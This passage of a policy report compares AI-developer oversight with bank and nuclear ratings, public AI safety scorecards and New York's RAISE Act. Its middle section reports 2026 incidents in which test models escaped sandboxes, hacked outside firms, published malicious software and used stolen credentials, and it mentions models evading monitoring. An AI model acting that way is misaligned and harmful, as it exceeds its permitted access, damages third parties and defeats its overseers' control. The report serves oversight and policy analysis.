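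The NRC's nearest equivalent to a poor composite rating was its watch list, which it began publishing in 1986. Senior managers met twice a year to decide which plants needed extra attention. *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process* (Travers 1999) describes two main groups: plants that could keep running under close monitoring, and plants that were shut down and needed the commissioners' permission to restart.

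The NRC had set up these meetings after the cooling-water supply failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985. Its inspectors had examined the plant's management controls the summer before but missed that equipment could fail so extensively. The NRC then introduced inspections that followed one safety system in detail from design to testing. An AI supervisor that examined only a developer's committees and procedures could miss technical faults in the same way.

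Over eleven years, the NRC put 41 plants on the watch list, 37% of the country's total. GAO found that the NRC had known that about half of these plants were performing poorly long before it listed them. The NRC listed Salem, in New Jersey, only after the owner had shut the plant for safety reasons. It never listed Cooper, in Nebraska, whose owner shut it in 1994 because of many safety deficiencies. GAO blamed the NRC's faith in backup safety systems and in owners' promises to improve.

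Publicity had led bank regulators to issue enforcement orders sooner, but it evidently did not make the NRC quick to list plants. NRC managers may have waited for stronger evidence, as bank examiners do before a downgrade, because listing a plant was costly for its owner. Utilities hated the watch list because the bad publicity often lowered their share prices, according to Nuclear Engineering International, though nobody has shown that share prices influenced NRC managers.

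The NRC also publicly listed superior performers. Several utilities complained that being left off the list, or later removed from it, could hurt their finances and public image, and everyone who commented on the question wanted the NRC to end the list. INPO can still honour its top plants, perhaps because investors don't see which ones lose that recognition.

### Why the NRC replaced its grades

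In 1996, the NRC hired the consulting firm Arthur Andersen to review how it chose plants for the watch list. *Staff Action Plan to Improve the Senior Management Meeting Process* (Callan 1997) reports that the meetings discussed most poorly performing plants, and that most of the NRC managers and utility executives the firm interviewed thought the listed plants belonged on the list. But the firm found that the decisions were highly subjective and sometimes inconsistent. The head of each regional office dominated the discussion of that region's plants, the meetings had no clear criteria for action, and the evidence was mostly about past problems.

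Arthur Andersen also found ten unlisted plants with performance indicators similar to those of listed plants, according to a GAO passage quoted in UCS's *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013). The managers might have had good private reasons to treat those plants differently, but without clear criteria, neither utilities nor the public could tell whether their reasons were good.

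SALP had similar faults. It covered such large areas over such long periods that an assessor could easily find a few examples to support a preconceived opinion (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, 2014). Examiners who grade a bank's management can pick examples in the same way.

The NRC suspended SALP in 1998, and in 1999 its staff recommended abolishing the watch list. In April 2000, a new Reactor Oversight Process replaced both. The NRC chose indicators it could count, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and power changes, and combined them with inspection findings to decide how much extra oversight each plant needed. The trial at nine plants used 19 indicators. The NRC posts the results online every quarter, so outsiders can see the evidence behind its decisions.

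NRC (2001) reports that an advisory panel called the new process a "notable improvement" after its first year. Lochbaum, a critic of the NRC, found it "less imperfect" than SALP. These are informed opinions about fairness and clarity, but they don't show that the indicators were better at identifying plants that would later have serious problems.

The new process was weakest at assessing the kind of problem that had shut Peach Bottom. In 2006, GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* identified safety culture as a significant weakness of the process and described the NRC's first major step to address it. A count of unplanned shutdowns won't reveal a sleeping crew if the reactor runs smoothly. An AI supervisor that used only countable measures, such as reported incidents, could similarly miss a company whose staff had stopped reporting them.

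### Did the grades predict anything?

Of these studies, the Arthur Andersen review comes closest to testing the NRC's judgements, but it did not measure how well those judgements predicted later trouble. The firm built a model from plants' performance indicators, and NRC staff reported that its results correlated with both past performance and the NRC's own decisions, with some anomalies. Staff then planned to judge an improved formula by whether it picked out the plants that managers had already chosen to discuss, so a formula that passed would reproduce the managers' mistakes as well as their good decisions.

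A better test would compare later equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns at plants with similar indicators but different grades. Researchers could run this test on the public SALP grades, but they would have to allow for the extra inspections at poorly graded plants, which might prevent some failures and uncover others. Outsiders can't run it on INPO's confidential grades.

INPO's supporters point instead to the industry's overall record. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power in a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010, it produced about 91% and typically had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but the NRC's rules and the money that utilities save by keeping reactors running may have too. The industry-wide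 trend also can't show whether plants rated 2 were safer than plants rated 3.

Meltdowns are too rare to settle the question. American power plants had none in the thirty years after the utilities founded INPO. With about 100 reactors, that is roughly 3,000 reactor-years of operation. If the risk of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only risks higher than 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the country would average one meltdown every ten years.

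Comparing outcomes across grades is harder still, because the highest- and lowest-rated plants all had zero meltdowns. Researchers can count smaller failures instead, but these are a good guide to the risk of disaster only if they have the same causes. Nuclear engineers know which systems prevent a meltdown and can count how often each one fails, but AI developers have no comparable list of failures that lead to a catastrophe.

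## Public scorecards of AI developers

Several outside groups already publish composite grades for AI developers. These groups have no power to inspect a company, so they work mostly from what the companies say about themselves.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence until 3 June on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public, such as research papers, benchmark results, news reports and model cards (developers' descriptions of a model's abilities and tests). The staff also sent each company 35 questions about things companies rarely publish, such as the independence of their outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

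Seven outside experts (six academics and the head of an advocacy group) then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
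|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
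| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade is an average, unlike a bank's composite rating, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety. The existential safety grade covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The index also counts watermarking, user privacy and military contracts, which matter to the public, but a supervisor would learn little from them about most catastrophic risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

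A letter grade can depend on one reviewer. OpenAI scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though the text of the institute's report calls its score a C+ in one place. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer raising OpenAI by a full letter in one domain would have added 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.024 points, to its overall score, roughly enough for the C+. Researchers have measured how much bank examiners disagree, but outsiders can't do the same for these reviewers because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

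The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

### SaferAI's ratings

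SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only safety frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains the method and applies it to the frameworks that twelve companies had published by October 2025. The figures below come from the paper's revised version.

The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, for 780 scores in all. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, 50% that it describes the practice with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise earns a higher score than a statement that the company "may" do something. OpenAI's framework got 90% for its safety advisory committee. It got 10%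 on stating how much risk the company would accept, because it defined severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but gave no acceptable probability.

One researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored risk governance. Two more checked the scores for consistency. The four dimensions count equally, but the criteria within them have different weights.

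Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each got 16%, Magic got 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework it then ranked third. The study discloses this conflict of interest.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could close much of that gap by copying one another. In risk analysis, even the best provisions would score only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

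Nearly all the companies shared some gaps. Their median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and none committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### How far the scorecards agree

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman created a third scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), which uses seven categories with fixed weights. The table compares the five developers that all three scorecards cover.

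| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, October 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

All three scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last. The five companies make ten pairs, and any two scorecards rank at least eight of them in the same order. But the scorecards aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's research tracker to grade existential safety.

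Companies' scores are much less informative than their rankings, because the scores depend on how strict each scorecard's standard is. In an early scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the best company met 82% of 42 recommended policies. The best company in SaferAI's ratings scored 34% because SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no company in the industry meets.

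Google DeepMind's scores show where the differences come from. SaferAI gave it 22% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis, 27% for risk treatment and 12% for governance. A September 2025 revision of the company's framework lowered the governance score by replacing the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". The AI Safety Index also gave the company mediocre grades for governance and frameworks. It gave better grades for tests the company had run (C+) and for information sharing (B-), based on evidence that SaferAI mostly ignores.

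Stelling and colleagues give this as the reason they rank Meta above Google DeepMind when other scorecards do the opposite. It can't be the whole reason, because the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's own indicators and still put Google DeepMind ahead on safety frameworks alone, with a C against a C-. The reviewers may have weighed the indicators differently or judged the same passages differently, or the companies' later revisions may have changed the order. Meta's lead in SaferAI's ratings is also only one point. It comes entirely from governance, where Meta got 15%, since the two companies' scores for identification, analysis and treatment add up to the same total.

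Weighting matters more in AI Lab Watch, where Google DeepMind leads OpenAI by four points, mostly because of its support for safety research and its planning. Without those two categories, which carry 20% of the weight, OpenAI would lead by 15.3% to 14.5%. Someone could reasonably leave them out, since a company can publish excellent research and still run its own models carelessly.

A supervisor could probably use any of these scorecards to tell the most careful developers from the least careful, but it couldn't use them to decide whether a company in the middle had crossed a threshold.

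### Objections and replies

A developer can object that it does more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that a framework exists so that outsiders can hold a company to its commitments, so the company should write them down. They also accept that a company can score well by promising an audit and then hiring a weak auditor, which they can't detect without seeing inside the company.

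The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed safety thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. Several frameworks therefore let a company consider what its competitors do. SaferAI gives these frameworks lower scores for this, because if one company lowers its standards, the others can cite it as a reason to lower theirs. SaferAI concedes that companies may need some way to coordinate.

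Cohere's framework leaves out some of the risks on the graders' list, including nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI replicating itself, because Cohere considers research on them immature. The graders still gave Cohere 10% or less for justifying its omissions. A reader who shares Cohere's doubts might think that score harsh.

Comparisons with Chinese companies raise a different difficulty because they tend to follow government standards rather than publish voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute now gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, but they still criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for leaving existential safety to the government.

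### Have the grades changed anything?

Companies have at least responded to the index by answering its survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. But answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade slightly just by replying.

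Five companies have also published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and those deadlines probably mattered more than the grades.

Scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* moved in both directions between the July 2025 and July 2026 editions. Meta rose from 1.06 to 1.32 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01, while Anthropic's score barely changed. xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65 and, for the first time since the index began, didn't return the survey. The indicators and the panel changed over that year, so small differences mean little.

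Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels, which is the clearest evidence against a race to the top. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic explained its change at length, which Stelling and colleagues credit as more transparent than unexplained edits. One of the index's reviewers thought the change had undermined frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic got the highest grade for its framework.

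Some companies have met criteria only on paper. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, left the limits out. At Meta, the institute's reviewers found the whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. SaferAI would have missed that because it reads only frameworks.

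Companies with the least dangerous models may also find it easiest to make promises. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. Those companies may have good ideas that the frontier companies should copy, or they may expect never to have to keep their promises.

### The testing incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking ability. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI later found that the models had affected more organisations than it had first reported, according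 to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.

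Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a configuration error too. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during tests run by the firm Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Irregular was also involved in the incidents at the other three developers.

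None of the scorecards measured the practice that failed, which was keeping test environments sealed and watching what models did inside them. The institute had stopped collecting evidence seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, but a later cutoff wouldn't have solved the problem. The institute's closest indicator covers controls on models during internal use, but not whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet. SaferAI's "containment" criteria mostly concern security against outsiders stealing a model.

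The index may even have rewarded exposure to this risk. OpenAI led the index's risk assessment domain because it ran a broad range of tests and used many outside testers. A developer that never tested its models for hacking ability would get a poor grade but could not have this kind of incident. The tests are still worth running, but a grader should check how safely companies run them. Grading companies one at a time also hides a weakness in a shared supplier.

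A supervisor with access to private records, such as a state office, wouldn't necessarily have done better. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched its logs. If an examiner had asked whether the environment was sealed, both would have mistakenly said yes. The examiner would have had to test the connection or read the logs to find out.

### Why incident counts mislead

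The four developers with disclosed incidents are also the four with the highest grades in the index. Four companies picked at random from the nine would have a 1 in 126 chance of being those four. These developers have some of the most capable models, run more tests of this kind, and disclose more about what goes wrong, so the overlap doesn't mean that good safety practices cause break-ins.

Outsiders hear only about the incidents that a company both detects and publishes. Suppose one company has four incidents, and detects and publishes them all. Another has ten, detects three and publishes one. Judged by published incidents, the second company appears four times as safe, even though it had more than twice as many incidents.

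Anthropic's incident count shows how much such counts depend on detection. Its first search found three incidents. The two affected organisations that it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so without the search the public count might have stayed at zero. In August, Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

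It also changed its view of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had recklessly pursued their task and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also admitted that its pre-release testing had not anticipated the incidents. A grade based on the July account would have been too high.

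Meta published less. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's first statement as brief and vague, though a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would publish a full retrospective after its investigation. Public databases don't fill the gap. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for what appears to be the same event, so anyone counting entries would count Meta twice. The entries also differ on what happened. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that the model altered another company's systems.

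For comparing developers, the rate of break-ins is more useful than the number. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Comparable rates from other developers would correct for how many tests each one runs, but not for how carefully each one searches.

A grader could therefore assess the search and the response instead of the total, looking at how many logs a company checked, how quickly it warned the victims, and whether an outsider verified the result. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent testing organisation, read its transcripts and question its staff. The index's reviewers already do some of this. They gave Alibaba Cloud credit for dealing properly with an incident in which its AI had acted without permission.

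In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. A duty to disclose would make companies' published counts easier to compare. But on its own it would discourage companies from searching their logs thoroughly, so a law would also need to specify which logs they must check and how often.

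## New York's AI office inside a bank regulator

From 1 January 2027, AI developers must report certain serious incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS). DFS also examines and rates banks, and was Signature Bank's state supervisor when it failed in 2023. The department therefore has experience with confidential ratings, but the new law gives it few of the powers over AI developers that bank examiners have over banks.

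The law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. Rating developers would also require people who can test models. The office might borrow some from a state research centre that Hochul announced in November. *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility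 and Research* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the centre's researchers will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them.

### Who must register, and who pays

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That covers a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. Because the test is based on revenue, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell would count as small. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but they don't have to register or send the office regular risk summaries.

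Registration opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each large developer to file a statement of its names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and to renew it every two years. No large developer may build, release or run a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This resembles a licence, but the section doesn't let the office refuse or revoke a registration on safety grounds. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that has to register.

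Large developers also pay for the office. The department divides the cost among them in "pro rata shares", though the section doesn't define whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. Companies this rich could easily afford a serious supervisor. If the office assigned fifteen examiners to each developer, at $300,000 a year each, the annual bill would be $4.5 million per developer, or 0.9% of the minimum revenue. But the charge covers only the cost of administering duties in the Act, so a developer could refuse to pay for examinations that the Act doesn't mention.

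### What the office will receive

Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has happened or have good reason to believe it. The legislation published by the New York State Assembly (2026) defines four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
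- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where a catastrophic risk is broadly one of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

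Most of the break-ins during tests in 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified. They caused no reported deaths or injuries, and at Anthropic a configuration error left the internet connection open, so the models didn't need to deceive anyone to get online. The OpenAI case is less clear. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that agents meant to stay isolated found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Lawyers could argue about whether that was deception and whether a test of hacking ability was designed to provoke it.

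An office that waited for such reports could go years without learning anything that distinguished one developer from another. The Act also doesn't specify which logs a company must search for incidents.

The regular summaries should be more useful for a rating. Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule, a large developer must summarise any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Narayan points out that laboratories often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and an examiner who saw only the summary couldn't tell whether the assessment was any good.

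A developer must also publish its safety framework and a report on each new model. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it keeps the originals for five years, but the Act doesn't expressly give the office a right to see them.

From 1 January 2028, the office must produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders. The report will include anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, along with any changes to the law that the office recommends. If a year has only one incident and newspapers have already covered it, readers may still be able to identify the developer.

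### Could the office grade developers?

The office's most useful power is to make rules. It can require further reports or publications that promote safety and transparency, including information about what happened after an incident. It could use this power to require something like a bank's quarterly accounts from every large developer, with figures such as how many hacking tests it ran, how many of the logs it searched, and how many times a model reached a real system. Standard figures would let the office compare companies even without a rating.

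The Act does not expressly authorize the department to enter a developer's premises, question its staff, test its models, grade the developer, order it to change its practices or delay a release. The department has wide investigative powers under other New York laws, but those laws mainly cover financial firms and products, and registering with a financial regulator does not make an AI company a bank.

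The office may not need the legislature's express permission to grade developers for purely internal use. An agency has to decide which reports to read first, and a rating from 1 to 5 is one way to do that. Heimann wanted something close to this from the original bank scale. But if the office tried to penalise a developer for its rating, for example by delaying a release because of a 4, the developer could argue that the legislature had never authorised this, and would probably win.

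The text of the law gives the department broader authority to make rules than to enforce them, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes both powers as broad. The office itself can impose fines only for faults in registration and unpaid fees. Penalizing a large developer for other violations, such as failing to report an incident or to follow its own safety framework, requires a lawsuit by the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

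A developer that followed its own framework could therefore get a poor grade and face no consequence beyond extra questions. It could also weaken the framework, provided it published the change and a justification within thirty days.

### Would the grade stay secret?

New York's Freedom of Information Law presumes that state agencies' records are open to the public. The RAISE Act exempts developers' incident reports and their reports on the risks of using models internally. It doesn't mention grades or any other opinion that the office forms about a developer.

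Even the exemption for developers' reports appears to contain a drafting mistake. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) exempts internal-use reports that developers submit under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption despite the error, since the same section requires the office to let developers submit these summaries confidentially.

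Other New York laws would protect a grade somewhat, but not dependably. The state's banking law makes examination reports confidential, but only for banks and other financial firms. The Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold internal documents that are not final determinations. The office could probably withhold a draft grade under that rule, but a grade it had sent to the developer would look more like a final determination. Agencies may also withhold information derived from a company's records if releasing it would substantially injure the company's competitive position. A bad grade is much more likely to meet that test than a good one, so refusing to release a grade could suggest that it was bad.

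The Act also exempts "any report" that the office sends to another government body. The office might argue that this covers a report containing a grade, but the phrase follows a passage about developers' incident reports and summaries, so a court could limit it to those.

The Act also doesn't stop a developer from revealing its own grade, and by Prescott's argument about silent banks, once one company did, the others would soon have to follow. To keep ratings confidential, the legislature would have to protect the office's records and forbid developers to disclose their grades. The ban on disclosure would be harder to defend in court, because it restricts what a company may say about itself.

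### Powers in California and Europe

California's SB 53 is the nearest equivalent to New York's law. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main differences, according to Davis Polk, are that California allows 15 days for an incident report and protects whistleblowers, while New York allows 72 hours and gives its office the power to make rules. Whistleblower protection could matter more for a rating than the shorter deadline. At Peach Bottom, contractors told the regulator what two sets of inspectors had missed. James's office runs a portal for tips from technology workers, but the RAISE Act doesn't protect those who use it.

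The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access that may include the source code. The European Commission, which includes the office, can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the evaluations are meant for cases where documents aren't enough or officials suspect a serious risk, not for routine examination. The Act also doesn't provide for an overall grade.

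| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | Without undue delay |
| Demanding more information | By making new rules | No express power | Yes |
| Testing a developer's models | No express power | No express power | Yes |
| Ordering changes | No express power | No express power | Yes |

### Examiners inside the laboratories

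Two New York legislators introduced a second bill in late October 2026 that would strengthen the state's law, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including well-funded laboratories with no revenue. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. The office could also limit the computing power a company used for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

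These examiners would supply much of the evidence that a rating needs. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. A legal right of access would help. How strict the examiners were would still depend largely on who chose and paid them, since a developer choosing its own would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

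Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would place evaluators inside the laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators on site every day could watch a test being set up or read the logs the next morning, which neither quarterly summaries nor an occasional European evaluation would allow. They would need permission to run their own checks, since a company's staff can be wrong about their test environment, as Anthropic's were. They would also face the same pressures as bank examiners who work with one company for years.

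### Federal attempts to override state law

Any New York rating might be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies need one "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge, or Congress would have to act.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). OpenAI's proposal, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would copy the main duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law and then override the states. Developers would still file much the same reports, but New York would probably lose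 the power to add its own rules, and with it the best legal basis for standard safety data. The draft Great American AI Act would require an independent third party to assess developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the Trump administration was also reviewing models under its own framework, which it had still not published in mid-October.

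New York's legislature prepared for a milder kind of federal law. The office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and developers that use it must send the office copies of their reports. Morrison Foerster thinks such provisions make courts less likely to find that federal law implicitly overrides the state laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether they would help against the executive order. In New York, the substitution applies only to incident reports, so developers would still owe the state summaries of internal risk, and that separate requirement would be easier to challenge in court.

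### Sharing reports between states

If Congress leaves AI regulation to the states, several of them may want the same information about the same few companies. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The office wouldn't need a new law to share them, because the RAISE Act lets it send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

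State financial regulators have at least one suitable platform, the State Examination System, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) built. They use it to share information and examine companies jointly, according to CSBS's *State Examination System*. Examiners also use it to request documents from companies, according to the State of Maine's *State Examination System (SES)*. If states ever rated AI developers, they could examine each one together and agree on a single grade, avoiding the disagreements between agencies that banks complain about.

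Sharing a report weakens its legal protection. New York's exemption applies only to the state's own records law. A copy sent to another state would come under that state's law, and without a similar exemption, that state might have to release it to anyone who asked. The office would have to check each recipient's law, but the Act says only that it "may" consider risks to trade secrets and security before it sends a report.

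Pooling the reports could also attract hackers. Summaries of internal risk could describe unreleased models and weak points in the controls around them, and a single break-in could expose this information for every large developer. The risk of a break-in grows with the number of agencies that have access. If each of ten agencies independently had a 2% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 18%. Strict limits on what each account can open would reduce the damage from a break-in, but attackers would still have just as many accounts to target.

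The states could keep the full summaries in New York and share only notices that they exist. Officials from other states would then read the summaries on the office's computers. A grade would be safer to share than a summary because it contains no technical details a hacker could use. But a grade is much easier to leak, since an official can tell it to a reporter in one sentence.

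## A trial rating of an AI developer

No law yet specifies what an AI supervisor should grade. The rating below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It uses the bank scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and its six components cover the main ways a developer could cause a catastrophe or fail to notice one coming.

| Component | Evidence an examiner would need | What a 2 looks like | What a 4 looks like |
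|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Raw test results; a version of the model without safeguards; a chance to rerun some tests | Tests cover the main dangers before release, with minor gaps | Tests skip a known danger or understate what the model can do |
| Safeguards against misuse | Records of blocked requests and banned accounts; the examiners' own attacks | Expert attackers need days to get through, and the developer soon closes the gap | Well-known tricks keep working for months |
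| Security of model weights | Access lists; network records; reports from hired attackers | Few people can copy the weights, and an attempt sets off an alarm | Many people can copy them, and nobody would notice |
| Oversight of internally used models | A list of every such model and its permissions; agents' logs; alerts | Monitors cover almost all agents, and staff read serious alerts within a day | Powerful agents have wide permissions, and nobody reads the alerts |
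| Incident response | Incident files; records of log searches; a surprise drill | The developer finds most incidents itself and warns victims quickly | It hears about incidents from outsiders, and they recur |
| Governance | Minutes; records of release decisions; private interviews with safety staff | The board sees bad results, and safety staff can delay a launch | Executives overrule safety staff and keep no record of why |

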